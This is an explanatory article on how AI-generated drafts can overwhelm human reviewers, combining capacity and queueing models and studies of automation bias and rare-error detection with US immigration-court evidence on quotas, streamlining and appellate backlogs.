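# What happens to human review when AI multiplies the work to be checked

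## How review works and what extra volume does to it

In many institutions, a qualified person has to check work before it takes effect, or soon afterwards. Judges read filings, patent examiners read applications, and software maintainers read proposed code. This depends on a rough balance between the amount of incoming work and the time competent people have to read it. Generative AI upsets that balance because people can now produce a draft filing, claim or program in minutes, while training a patent examiner or a pathologist still takes years. The effect on the quality of checking is partly arithmetic, which a small office can illustrate, and partly psychological.

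Suppose the office has two reviewers who together work 80 hours a week. It receives 160 items a week, such as benefit claims, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check one properly. The items are *upstream output*, the drafts, filings, claims or decisions that exist before a person checks them. *Downstream review* is the human check that they must pass, before or after they take effect. The office's *review capacity*, the qualified reviewer time available in a period, is 80 hours a week. The *per-item load*, the reviewer time that one item needs at the required depth, is 30 minutes. Items that wait for review form a *backlog*, and an error that the reviewer misses is an *escaped error*.

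### The capacity constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about AI-written submissions to patent offices, courts and journals, writes the balance as an inequality. If V is the number of items per period, L the per-item load and C the review capacity, then proper review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

Checking the office's 160 items at half an hour each takes 80 hours, which is exactly its limit. If AI drafting triples the number of items to 480, checking them all to the same depth would take 240 hours, and the office would still have only 80. Four things can change in response.

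Extra volume can lengthen waiting times. If the reviewers keep spending 30 minutes on each item, the backlog grows by 320 items a week and reaches 3,200 after ten weeks, which is 20 weeks of work. They can instead check less thoroughly, spending ten minutes on each item. Taken far enough, this produces *nominal review*, which happens on paper but is too brief or shallow to catch errors. The office can also check a smaller share of the items, reading 160 carefully and approving the other 320 without review.

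Reviewers' willingness to disagree is the last thing to decline, and the decline is harder to see on a timesheet. Approving an item usually takes a click, while rejecting it means writing down reasons or finding the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures labelled as AI output. The study randomly assigned some participants only to mark wrong figures and others to type in the correct figure as well. The second group flagged slightly fewer figures and let slightly more wrong ones through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

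Management decides which of the four will give way, though often without framing the decision like this. A *completion quota* is a required or expected number of decisions per reviewer per period. It keeps waiting time down but reduces depth. A *throughput limit* is a deliberate cap on how much people may submit, or how much the office may admit or decide, in a period. It protects depth, but some people have to wait or go away.

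L is also not necessarily constant. Naito splits it into three parts: identifying what kind of statement a passage is (a fact, an inference, an opinion), judging it by the standard for that kind, and acting on the judgment, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection. More accurate AI should make the judging easier, but it doesn't reduce the work of writing rejections or of repairing and following up on accepted items. Naito also expects identifying the kind of statement to get harder when a reviewer cannot tell where a text came from, but nobody has measured by how much.

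Any office can break the inequality in a busy month. Naito is concerned with places where it stays broken, and names three conditions for that: people rather than AI systems answer for the errors, capacity grows slowly, and anyone may submit. A hospital department that reads its own patients' scans fails the last condition, since easier drafting does not increase its caseload. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, though as bookkeeping it is close to a truism. Evidence is needed to show which of the four things gives way in a given place, and how much harm follows.

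### A queueing model of AI-assisted work

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, go further than the inequality and treat the office as a queue. Tasks arrive at random and compete for one pool of human attention. AI produces a draft at almost no human cost, and a reviewer spends r hours checking it. The chance that an error survives the check is

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the chance that an unchecked draft contains an error, and p∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of review would find. κ measures the reviewer's skill, and a higher κ means that each hour of checking catches more errors. Because the form is exponential, each minute of checking catches less than the one before. The two-reviewer office example uses the invented values p0 = 0.10, p∞ = 0.01 and κ = 4 per hour. After half an hour of checking per draft, 2.2% of drafts still contain an error.

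An error that gets past review comes back as a complaint, a correction or a repair, often to the same team. If a repair takes μR hours on average, an AI-drafted item reviewed for r hours takes an average of r + p(r)μR hours of the team's time, where p(r) is the probability that an error gets past that review. Most items take only r hours, but a few take far more.

The next step is waiting time. Let ρ be utilisation, the hours of work arriving per week divided by the hours available. A standard result from the 1930s, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, then gives

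average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

where m is the average human time per item and c² measures how much that time varies from one item to the next. The first factor is the congestion factor. It equals 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy, and it has no upper limit as utilisation approaches 100%. In the example office, 80% utilisation means 128 items a week and 95% means 152. So 24 extra items, fewer than five a day, lengthen the average wait from half an hour to nearly two and a half hours, even if every check takes exactly 30 minutes. At 160 items the formula gives no finite answer. An office with exactly enough staff on paper is already overloaded once items arrive irregularly.

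The paper's main result comes from the middle factor. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a task that takes about an hour by hand, with little variation, with an AI-assisted version that needs a half-hour check but has a 15% chance of coming back for a repair of more than two hours. The AI-assisted version averages 51 minutes, 15% less, but its times vary far more, and variation lengthens queues. If a manual team is busy half the time, switching to AI assistance raises the average wait from 33 minutes to 42. AI assistance shortens the wait only when the manual team is busy more than about 76% of the time. At 90%, it cuts the wait from about five hours to about three.

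#### Why busy reviewers check less

So far every draft has received the same r. Real reviewers glance at a draft, form an idea of how risky it is, and decide how long to spend. In the model, the reviewer puts the probability of an error at π. An hour of checking has a cost θ, because everything else in the queue waits an hour longer, and an escaped error has a cost K. The reviewer picks the r that makes

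θr + Kπe^(−κr)

as small as possible (leaving aside the errors that no review can catch). The answer is a threshold. Drafts with π below θ/(κK) get no check at all, and drafts above it get (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ) hours.

With κ still at 4, suppose that missing an error is equivalent to losing five hours and that an hour of checking is equivalent to losing one. The threshold is then 5%, and a draft with a 10% chance of error gets about ten minutes. If the queue lengthens until an hour of checking is equivalent to losing three, the threshold rises to 15% and the same draft goes through unread. Skipping it is a sensible response to the longer queue and doesn't mean the reviewer has become lazy or careless.

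Congestion also determines θ, and checking adds to congestion, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for values of the two that are consistent with each other. In one calculation, they keep the arrival rate fixed and make risky drafts more common. These drafts take up more reviewer time, which becomes scarcer, and the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. Reviewers then skip medium-risk drafts they would have checked before, and spend less time on riskier drafts than they previously would have at the same level of risk. The effect matters most where busy periods also bring harder cases.

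#### When AI relieves an overloaded team

The same equations can come out in favour of AI. If doing a task by hand takes τH hours, AI assistance reduces the team's load whenever

r + p(r)μR < τH

AI saves time only if checking plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the job from scratch. With the example office's values, a half-hour check and five-hour repairs, an AI-drafted item takes about 37 minutes of human time. If the manual version takes an hour, AI saves about 23 minutes per item, and repairs would have to average more than 22 hours before AI became slower. Suppose the team receives 100 such tasks a week and has 80 hours to do them. Doing them all by hand would take 100 hours, so the backlog would keep growing. Sending just over half of the tasks through AI would stop the growth. But at the 51 minutes per item of the earlier comparison, even using AI for every task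 would take 85 hours, so the backlog would grow under any mix of AI and manual work.

This result depends on two conditions. First, the number of tasks has to stay the same, but cheaper drafting may well bring in more of them, a response that Bartolucci and Vivo say their model leaves out. Second, the cost estimate has to include every repair. If claimants or another department bear the cost of errors that review misses, AI assistance looks cheaper than it is.

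These results are theoretical, and the paper fits none of its curves to data from a real office. It treats a whole team as a single server and assumes that longer checking makes escaped errors rarer but no less severe. If careful review catches the worst errors first, as seems likely in many jobs, AI assistance does better than it does in the model. Direct evidence on time per item has to come from elsewhere, especially patent examination.

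### The office at triple volume

Based on the error curve, the two reviewers miss about 3.5 errors per week when they check 160 items for 30 minutes each. When they check 480 items for ten minutes each, they miss an error in 5.6% of drafts, or about 27 per week. Missed errors therefore rise almost eightfold when volume triples. Responses other than shortening each review would give different totals.

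| Situation | Time per item | Escaped errors per week | Growth of backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 items, two reviewers | 30 minutes | 3.5 | none |
| 480 items, all get a short check | 10 minutes | 27 | none |
| 480 items, a random third get a full check | 30 minutes or none | 35.5 | none |
| 480 items, full checks only, the rest wait | 30 minutes | 3.5 | 320 items a week |
| 480 items, six reviewers | 30 minutes | 10.6 | none |

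The first minutes of a review catch the most errors, so spending ten minutes on every draft catches more than spending thirty minutes on a random third. Fully checking only a third can work better if reviewers can tell which drafts are risky. If a perfect signal put every faulty draft into that third, 10.6 errors would escape, the same number as if the office had hired four more people. Real signals fall between random and perfect, so sorting by risk may help a good deal, depending on how accurate the signal is.

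Hiring more reviewers restores the old error rate, but three times as many errors still get through. Even unlimited review would miss 4.8 a week, since one draft in a hundred contains an error that no reviewer would find. Whether this is worse than before depends on the value of the extra 320 items. If they are valid claims that nobody would otherwise have filed, 10.6 mistakes may be acceptable.

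The table also leaves out repairs. Suppose each escaped error comes back and takes an hour to fix. At 160 items, repairs take less than four hours a week, leaving nearly 29 minutes to check each item. At 480 items, the office settles at under six minutes per item, with 34 errors escaping each week and taking 34 of its 80 hours to fix. If each repair took two hours, the office could not keep up. Even if it stopped checking, the 48 faulty drafts would need 96 hours of repairs a week, more than the 80 hours it has.

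This is the closest thing to a collapse in the arithmetic, and it depends on errors coming back to the people who missed them. When others bear the consequences, the decline is gradual and the office may not notice it.

### Why the office may not notice

The office can count the errors it catches but not the ones it misses, at least not at the time. In Naito's notation, if V drafts contain errors with probability p and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, the office catches Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d).

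At 160 items a week, 16 drafts are faulty and the reviewers catch about 12. At 480 items with short checks, 48 are faulty and they catch 21. The share of errors they detect falls from 78% to 44%, but a manager could miss this in the weekly figures. Corrections rise by more than two thirds, with the same staff and no backlog, and the share of items sent back falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, which could easily pass for better drafting.

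Outside feedback on decisions arrives late and is incomplete. Some claimants complain. In systems with appeals, a higher body may issue a *reversal*, which overturns all or part of the decision under review. But people appeal only some wrong decisions, and hardly ever appeal errors in their favour.

Asking reviewers is not a reliable way to find out whether a system has become less accurate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians used a diagnostic aid whose reliability declined during the session. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. The physicians' confidence and their trust in the aid did fall over the session, so they registered something, but few could have warned anyone about the decline.

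A more promising method is to plant errors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend adding known-bad items to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. They also suggest re-evaluating past cases with ample time and comparing the results with what reviewers found under load. Even a crude planted-error test would be enough for the two-reviewer office. With 50 planted errors, the reviewers should catch about 39 at the old pace and about 22 at the new one.

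### Automation bias

In the error curve, the reviewer's detection skill κ stays the same however the draft was produced. Research on people working with machines gives reasons to doubt that. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for this bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians. Half of the doctors saw the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the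 six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

In this study, bad advice clearly did damage even though the doctors knew to look out for it and were free to ignore it. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice in three cases rather than doctors following bad advice against their own better judgment.

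The evidence is mixed on whether the time pressure in an overloaded office makes the bias worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI suggestions, with a time limit on half of the images. AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts relied more on the suggestion. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave found that faulty AI answers lowered accuracy on reasoning puzzles with or without time pressure.

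*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks that matched their real work, while five of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for offices staffed by specialists, but less so if extra volume makes them care mainly about finishing the work.

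### Rare errors

Better AI probably helps by lowering p0, the share of drafts with errors. But it may help less than the fall in p0 suggests, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how the rarity of cancer affects its detection in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found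 seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to people with this training.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so the comparison is imperfect. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed real patients were at stake. They could not have run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

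*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supports the effect. When targets are rare, people can still tell targets from non-targets about as well, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. This shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, so laboratory studies may overstate what happens in jobs without such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may point to publication bias.

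Nearly all of this research concerns people searching images. The findings plausibly extend to someone reading benefit claims or code, but this is unproven. Caruso and colleagues note that rarity has the opposite effect in some experiments where people sort items into categories one at a time without feedback. Participants broaden the rare category and start to see it where it is absent. An office reviewer gets little feedback and does some of both tasks, searching a document for mistakes and then classing it as acceptable or not. It is therefore unclear whether cleaner drafts lead reviewers to miss more errors per faulty item or to reject more items needlessly.

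## Immigration cases in the United States: faster decisions, flooded courts and quotas

Immigration judges in the United States decide whether the government may deport people. For more than twenty years, they and the board that hears appeals of their decisions have had more cases than they can handle, and the Justice Department, which runs both, has repeatedly pushed them to decide faster. Researchers have measured two episodes, in 2002 and 2018, in which policy changes created this pressure. AI played no part in either, so they show how volume and quotas by themselves affect review.

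### Three levels of decision

A deportation case, officially a removal case, starts before an immigration judge, who decides whether the person is removable and whether they qualify for asylum or some other protection. Asylum applicants have to show persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, on one of five grounds such as religion or political opinion, and much of the evidence is often their own account of violence abroad. The losing side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and the loser there can go to a federal appeals court, or circuit court. Immigration judges and the Board work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), a unit of the Justice Department. They are not part of the judicial branch, as García Hernández (2026) explains in *Supreme Court asylum decision burdens already overworked DOJ*, and each new administration can change their instructions.

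A single Board member usually handles an appeal, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the member's options in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). If the judge reached the correct result, any errors were harmless, and the case raises nothing new or substantial, the member affirms the result without writing an opinion. Otherwise, the member writes a brief order or refers the case to a three-member panel, for instance because the judge made a clear factual error. Agreeing with the judge therefore takes less work than disagreeing, an imbalance that Beck and colleagues also built into their emissions experiment.

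Many people in immigration courts would struggle to catch a hurried judge's mistakes on their own. The law allows them a lawyer, but the government does not pay for one, and only 33% had one in 2024.

### The 2002 streamlining

In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals. Until then, panels of three had decided most appeals. In March the Board's chair extended a streamlined procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals, so that one member could decide alone and affirm without giving reasons. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) reports that the Board doubled its output almost immediately. More of its decisions now upheld deportation, and over half were summary orders that gave no explanation.

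Much of the work then moved up to the circuit courts, which have to act on every appeal they receive. A larger share of the people who lost at the Board now appealed to these courts. About three quarters of them had had their hearings in the territory of the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) or the Ninth (California and other western states), and the law sent their appeals there. Caseloads in both courts rose by more than 40% and stayed high for years, while those in the other circuits changed little.

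The courts' capacity to review cases hardly changed during the surge, because Congress had created no circuit judgeships since 1990 and the staffing budget did not grow much. Judges also could not let every case wait, because circuit courts limit delay by shaming their members, who have to explain at meetings why an opinion is overdue. If the number of judges is fixed and the backlog can grow only so far, the obvious way to keep up is to review each case less thoroughly.

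### What happened to unrelated cases

Two circuit judges, John Gibbons and Richard Posner, had already suggested that busy appeals courts were deferring more to trial judges. Gibbons pointed to a long decline in reversals as caseloads grew. But reversals also fall if appeals get weaker, for example because more prisoners appeal. Posner later said he had no impression that quality had suffered.

To separate these explanations, Huang studied civil appeals from the federal trial courts, in areas such as contracts, copyright and employment discrimination, rather than the immigration appeals themselves. Deportation policy has no bearing on whether a copyright appeal deserves to succeed. Immigration appeals also bypass the trial courts, so the surge could not have changed how trial judges handled their civil cases. The immigration appeals were most likely to affect the civil appeals by taking up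 the time of circuit judges and their staff. Huang left out criminal and prisoner cases because new statutes and rulings were changing them in the same years.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in reversal rates in the two flooded circuits and subtracts the change in nine other circuits over the same period, which should remove the effect of anything that influenced all federal courts. Huang counts a decision to send a case back as a reversal. The data run from late 1997 to autumn 2005.

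Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. That is roughly 40 fewer reversals per 1,000 civil appeals, a drop of 30% to 40%.

| Civil appeals included | Fall in reversal rate, Second Circuit | Fall in reversal rate, Ninth Circuit |
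| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.8 points | 3.9 to 4.2 points |
| Only those with lawyers on both sides | 4.8 to 5.1 points | 4.5 to 4.7 points |
| Lawyers on both sides, federal government not involved | 6.0 to 6.7 points | 3.6 to 4.0 points |
| All, assuming that an earlier upward trend would have continued | 5.1 to 5.3 points | 5.4 points |

The ranges reflect two assumptions about how long the surge took to have an effect. The second and third rows check for other causes by removing appeals by people without lawyers, which courts handle separately, and appeals involving government lawyers, whom the surge may also have overstretched. The fall in reversals remains when Huang removes both groups. The last row gives the largest estimate for all civil appeals, because reversals in the flooded circuits had been rising before 2002. Huang prefers the first row because part of that rise was a recovery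 from an earlier crisis.

The earlier crisis provides a second test, in which the court was losing judges rather than gaining cases. From 1996, judges left the Second Circuit and the Senate did not confirm replacements. By early 1998, five of the thirteen seats were empty and the chief judge declared a judicial emergency. Reversals fell sharply, then rebounded once the Senate filled four of the seats later that year.

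The judges' politics don't easily explain this pattern. Four of the five judges who left were Republican appointees, and President Clinton chose all the replacements, so the court became more Democratic both when reversals fell and when they recovered.

The four-point figure is only approximate. The comparison covers just eleven courts and the whole result depends on two of them, so the standard errors of about one point probably overstate the precision. Huang also warns against applying the figure to other courts, since cases differ in difficulty and courts differ in spare capacity. But the fall appears in both flooded courts, and twice in the Second Circuit, and it is hard to think of anything other than workload that would explain all of this.

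Huang's data do not identify individual judges, so they cannot show how the change came about, but it could have happened without any judge deciding to be more lenient. Judge Ruggero Aldisert had warned that courts may affirm some cases because a reversal needs a researched opinion, which takes time to write. Judge Patricia Wald described courts under time pressure rejecting an argument because the lawyer failed to raise it properly at trial, which tends to help whoever won there. Staff attorneys and clerks may also have passed less information up to the judges.

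### Silent splits

Appeals courts are supposed to apply fixed standards of review. They consider questions of law afresh (*de novo* review) but leave a trial judge's finding of fact alone unless it is clearly wrong. Lawyers have to state the standard in their briefs, and nearly every opinion recites it. But a judge can spend an hour looking for clear error instead of a day and still describe the standard in the same words. The vacancy crisis suggests that judges put in less effort while the stated standards stayed the same, since the formal rules would otherwise have had to change sharply and then change back within about two years.

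Huang calls the result a *silent split*. When circuits openly disagree about the law in their opinions, the Supreme Court can take a case to settle it, but readers can't tell from the opinions that one circuit defers more because it is busier. Petitions claiming that a court misapplied the correct standard get little attention, because the Supreme Court's clerks almost always recommend denying them.

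The people bringing appeals apparently did not notice either, since they kept filing civil appeals at the same slowly declining rate as in the other circuits. Even the vacancy crisis, which the Second Circuit announced publicly, had no visible effect on filings.

Publishing each court's reversal rate would be of limited help. A court with a high rate may receive more appeals that deserve to win, and judges who know that others are watching the rate may start aiming for a particular number. Huang could detect the drift only because an outside decision had flooded two courts but not the others. Huang recommends preventing the differences, rather than monitoring for them, by matching judges and budgets to each circuit's workload.

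### Whether lighter review was worse review

Huang acknowledges that fewer reversals do not necessarily mean more wrong results. Appeals judges are not always better lawyers than trial judges, and Judge Calvert Magruder thought the main advantage of appeals judges was having more time to think. Without that time, a panel that overrules a trial judge may replace a considered answer with a hasty one. It would then make sense for a busy court to defer more, and forcing an overloaded court to reverse at its old rate could introduce errors.

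This is a good argument against ordering busy courts to reverse more. It is less convincing as evidence that nothing was lost, because some errors that an unhurried panel would have corrected presumably now stand. It also depends on judges having deferred because they doubted their own judgment. If they affirmed because affirming is quicker to write up, there is no special reason to think the trial judge was right. The study can't settle this because nobody knows which of the missing reversals would have been correct. One way to find out would be to re-decide a sample of the affirmed cases with plenty of time.

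### The 2018 quota

In June 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended performance measures for the immigration courts, including goals for completing cases. By that December, immigration judges had about 650,000 pending cases. EOIR's director announced new measures in an email to all judges, *Immigration Judge Performance Metrics* (McHenry, 2018), and they took effect on October 1, 2018.

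To be rated satisfactory, a judge had to complete at least 700 cases a year, have fewer than 15% sent back by the Board or a circuit court, and meet at least half of a set of deadlines. One deadline was to decide 85% of detained people's cases within three days of the hearing, according to the plan's text, which the American Immigration Lawyers Association posted online (AILA, 2019). A judge who works 1,900 hours a year and completes 700 cases has less than three hours per case for all the hearings, reading and writing.

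The plan set a completion quota for speed and a ceiling on returned cases for accuracy, but the accuracy measure was weakest for some of the quickest decisions. When someone misses a hearing, the judge can order removal *in absentia*, meaning in the person's absence. The order takes little time and counts as a completion. It is unlikely ever to count as a returned case, because the person cannot appeal it directly and can only ask the judge to cancel it on narrow grounds.

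A team of political scientists used EOIR's records of individual hearings to measure the quota's effects. They included only the 335 judges who heard cases in both the year before and the year after the quota began, so that turnover among judges could not explain the results. *In absentia* orders rose from 13.4% of hearings to 18.3%, and removals on the merits, where the judge rules on the person's case, rose from 30.7% to 38.8%.

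These raw increases overstate the quota's effect, because the people coming before the judges were changing too. The researchers therefore matched decisions made after the quota with earlier decisions by the same judge in the same city, in cases where the people had the same nationality, language and custody status and were alike in whether they had a lawyer and whether they sought asylum.

| Type of removal order | Year before | Year after | Raw increase | Increase between matched cases | Extra orders in the first year |
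| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *In absentia* | 13.4% of hearings | 18.3% of hearings | 4.9 points | about 1 point | about 5,000 |
| On the merits | 30.7% of cases | 38.8% of cases | 8.1 points | 2.2 points | nearly 7,000 |

Matching removes about four fifths of the first increase and nearly three quarters of the second. The remaining effects are modest for any one case but add up to thousands of people.

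The quota applied to every judge, so the researchers had no unaffected group like Huang's nine circuits, and their estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2018, for example, the attorney general had narrowed asylum for people fleeing domestic and gang violence, which could raise removals without any quota. Two checks reduce this concern. The increase also appears when the comparison covers only two months on either side of October 1, and the researchers found smaller effects when they pretended that the quota had started on other dates. The sample leaves out judges who retired rather than work under the quota, and at least a handful reportedly did so.

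### Haste or political pressure

A quota could increase removals just by hurrying judges. Asylum applicants have to prove their claims, so shorter hearings and less time to gather evidence probably hurt them more than they hurt the government. But the judges also knew which results the administration preferred. Attorney General Jeff Sessions told them that "volume is critical" and, separately, asked for their help in ending unlawfulness in the immigration system.

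Democratic and Republican judges responded differently to the quota, which suggests that haste was not the only cause. The researchers identified most judges' parties from voter records. *In absentia* orders rose by 1.6 points and merits removals by 3.6 among Democrats, while neither changed by a statistically detectable amount among Republicans. Women and judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies also shifted more than their colleagues. The researchers conclude that the quota worked as a tool of political control, since it mostly changed the decisions of the judges who had been least inclined to order removals.

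That is probably a large part of the explanation, but haste could produce a similar pattern. Judges who grant asylum more often may also be slower, so they would have had to speed up more to meet the quota of 700 cases. Sorting judges by their earlier completion rates would test this better than the main analysis, which sorts them by party and background.

The 15% ceiling makes the two even harder to separate. A returned case means that the Board or a court disagreed with the judge, and the Trump administration had chosen a large majority of the Board's members. So a judge who had no views on immigration policy and only wanted a good rating would have had a reason to grant fewer claims.

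The study also measures only outcomes. If the matched cases really were alike, some of the decisions on one side of October 1 were presumably wrong, but the figures do not show which side. A supporter of the policy could argue that judges had previously been too generous. This argument is weaker for *in absentia* orders, because the judge never weighs the claim, and someone with a strong case gets the same order as someone with no case.

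### Court-wide targets and dismissals

EOIR withdrew the individual quotas on October 19, 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and had not reinstated them when its acting director issued new targets in September 2025. The new targets, set out in *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), apply to whole courts. Each court should complete 95% of new cases within 60 days if the person is detained and within a year if not, except for cases that have to wait for another agency or a court. It should also finish 95% of merits hearings on the first scheduled date, which leaves little room for a judge who wants more evidence. Unlike the 2018 plan, the new targets do not limit returned cases. The only quality target is that court records should be accurate and complete.

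Owen argues that critics of the old 700-case quota exaggerated, since judges completed an average of 958 cases each in the 2024 fiscal year without one. This is good evidence that judges could complete 700 cases, but weaker evidence that they could decide 700 contested claims with care, because some completions take far less work than others. García Hernández notes that under President Biden judges dismissed more asylum claims for policy reasons than they decided on the facts. Jennifer Peyton, a Chicago judge whom the administration fired in July 2025, told The Indiana Lawyer, in *Immigration courts given 'performance metrics'*, that the new targets were unachievable, especially in understaffed courts.

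Dismissals may now put more pressure on judges than targets do. García Hernández reports that the number of immigration judges fell from 735 in fiscal year 2024 to 634 in 2025 and 557 in the first quarter of 2026, as some left voluntarily and the administration fired others. In 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, held that the attorney general can remove immigration judges without cause, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported Justice Department fired 20 immigration judges*. A judge's immediate worry under the 2018 plan was a poor rating, but even a good one now offers little protection.

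In *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced* (Katz, 2026), judges say that the mass firings are influencing outcomes. Unlike the evidence on the quota, their testimony does not come with a before-and-after comparison, but the overall figures are consistent with it. The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours stricter immigration rules, reports in *DOJ Tweets About Decline Immigration Court Backlog Where Are Stats* (2026) that judges issued 15% more decisions in removal cases in the 2025 fiscal year than the year before, but 57% more deportation orders, so the share of decisions that ended in deportation rose from about 47% to 63%. Changes in the law, in enforcement and in who was in court could account for some of that rise.

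The courts have since become faster. EOIR (2026) announced that they completed nearly 974,000 cases in the 2026 fiscal year, a record, and that the backlog had shrunk by more than 678,000 cases since January 2025. It was over 4.18 million at that time (EOIR, 2025), so about 3.5 million cases remain. The agency also hired a record number of permanent judges during the year, over 300, as well as temporary ones. The additional judges can therefore account for part of the extra output, though many of them are new to the job.

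Courts have also been scheduling far more people at once. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders*, an Associated Press report (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026), describes "mega" days, when a judge has more than 50 cases. The courts held over 1,300 such hearings in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. One judge in Harlingen, Texas, had about 90 cases in a day, most of which took less than five minutes. These are master hearings, preliminary sessions largely for scheduling and paperwork, so their length doesn't show how long a judge spends on an asylum claim. But the Harlingen judge also used the session to refuse requests for more time to gather evidence.

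People now often get little more than a month's notice of a hearing, down from about six months. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share who missed their hearings rose from about 20% to 40%, and monthly deportation orders rose from almost 33,000 to about 79,000. These figures come from Mobile Pathways, a nonprofit that supplies court data to immigrants and their lawyers. Shorter notice is a plausible cause of the rise in missed hearings, though some people may also stay away because they fear arrest. One man missed a hearing in Seattle after breaking both legs in a vehicle accident, and the court ordered his removal.

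The two-reviewer office approved items unread when it ran out of time, whereas an immigration judge usually refuses an asylum claim unread when the applicant misses a hearing, because the court treats the application as abandoned. These refusals shrink the backlog quickly, and the backlog figures do not distinguish them from careful decisions.

The Justice Department says that judges still handle every case fairly, and that delay harms immigrants with valid claims. The second point is serious, since someone entitled to asylum may wait years for an answer. Andrew Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies supports the faster hearings but worries that judges with too many cases may burn out or deny people due process.

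### The Board's backlog and the 2026 appellate rule

Pending appeals at the Board rose by 58% between September 2024 and December 2025, to almost 250,000, according to García Hernández. In April 2025 the Justice Department cut the Board's permanent members from 28 to 15. The Board completed nearly 46,400 cases in the 2026 fiscal year, its highest total in 20 years, but at that pace it would need more than five years to clear the pending appeals even if nobody filed another.

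The administration responded by trying to make most review optional. EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), a rule published on February 6, would have made the Board dismiss every appeal unless a majority of its permanent members voted within ten days to hear it. It also cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to ten. Democracy Forward (2026), which represented groups suing to stop the rule, adds that the Board could dismiss an appeal before the hearing had been transcribed, and that both sides would have to file their briefs within the same 20 days, with no replies unless the Board invited them.

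The rule would have worked much like a cap on the number of appeals reviewed. Members would have had more time for the appeals they accepted, but the other appellants would have lost the Board's review. Members would have found it hard to choose appeals well, because they would sometimes have had to vote without a transcript, where many of a judge's errors would show up.

EOIR said the rule was necessary to deal with an overwhelming backlog. Fourteen former permanent and temporary Board members opposed it in *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026). The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (2026), which helps lawyers with asylum appeals, argued that EOIR should have considered hiring more support staff for the Board and improving immigration judges' decisions so that fewer people would need to appeal.

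On March 8, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss of the district court in Washington struck down its central parts, including the automatic dismissals, the ten-day deadline and a provision on waiver. He did so mainly because EOIR had not first notified the public and given it a chance to comment. Moss did not decide whether the Board may review appeals this selectively, so EOIR could try again after taking comments. He left other changes in place, including the simultaneous briefs, because the groups had not shown that these would cause irreparable harm. In June 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026), an advisory for immigration lawyers, still listed several provisions as blocked.

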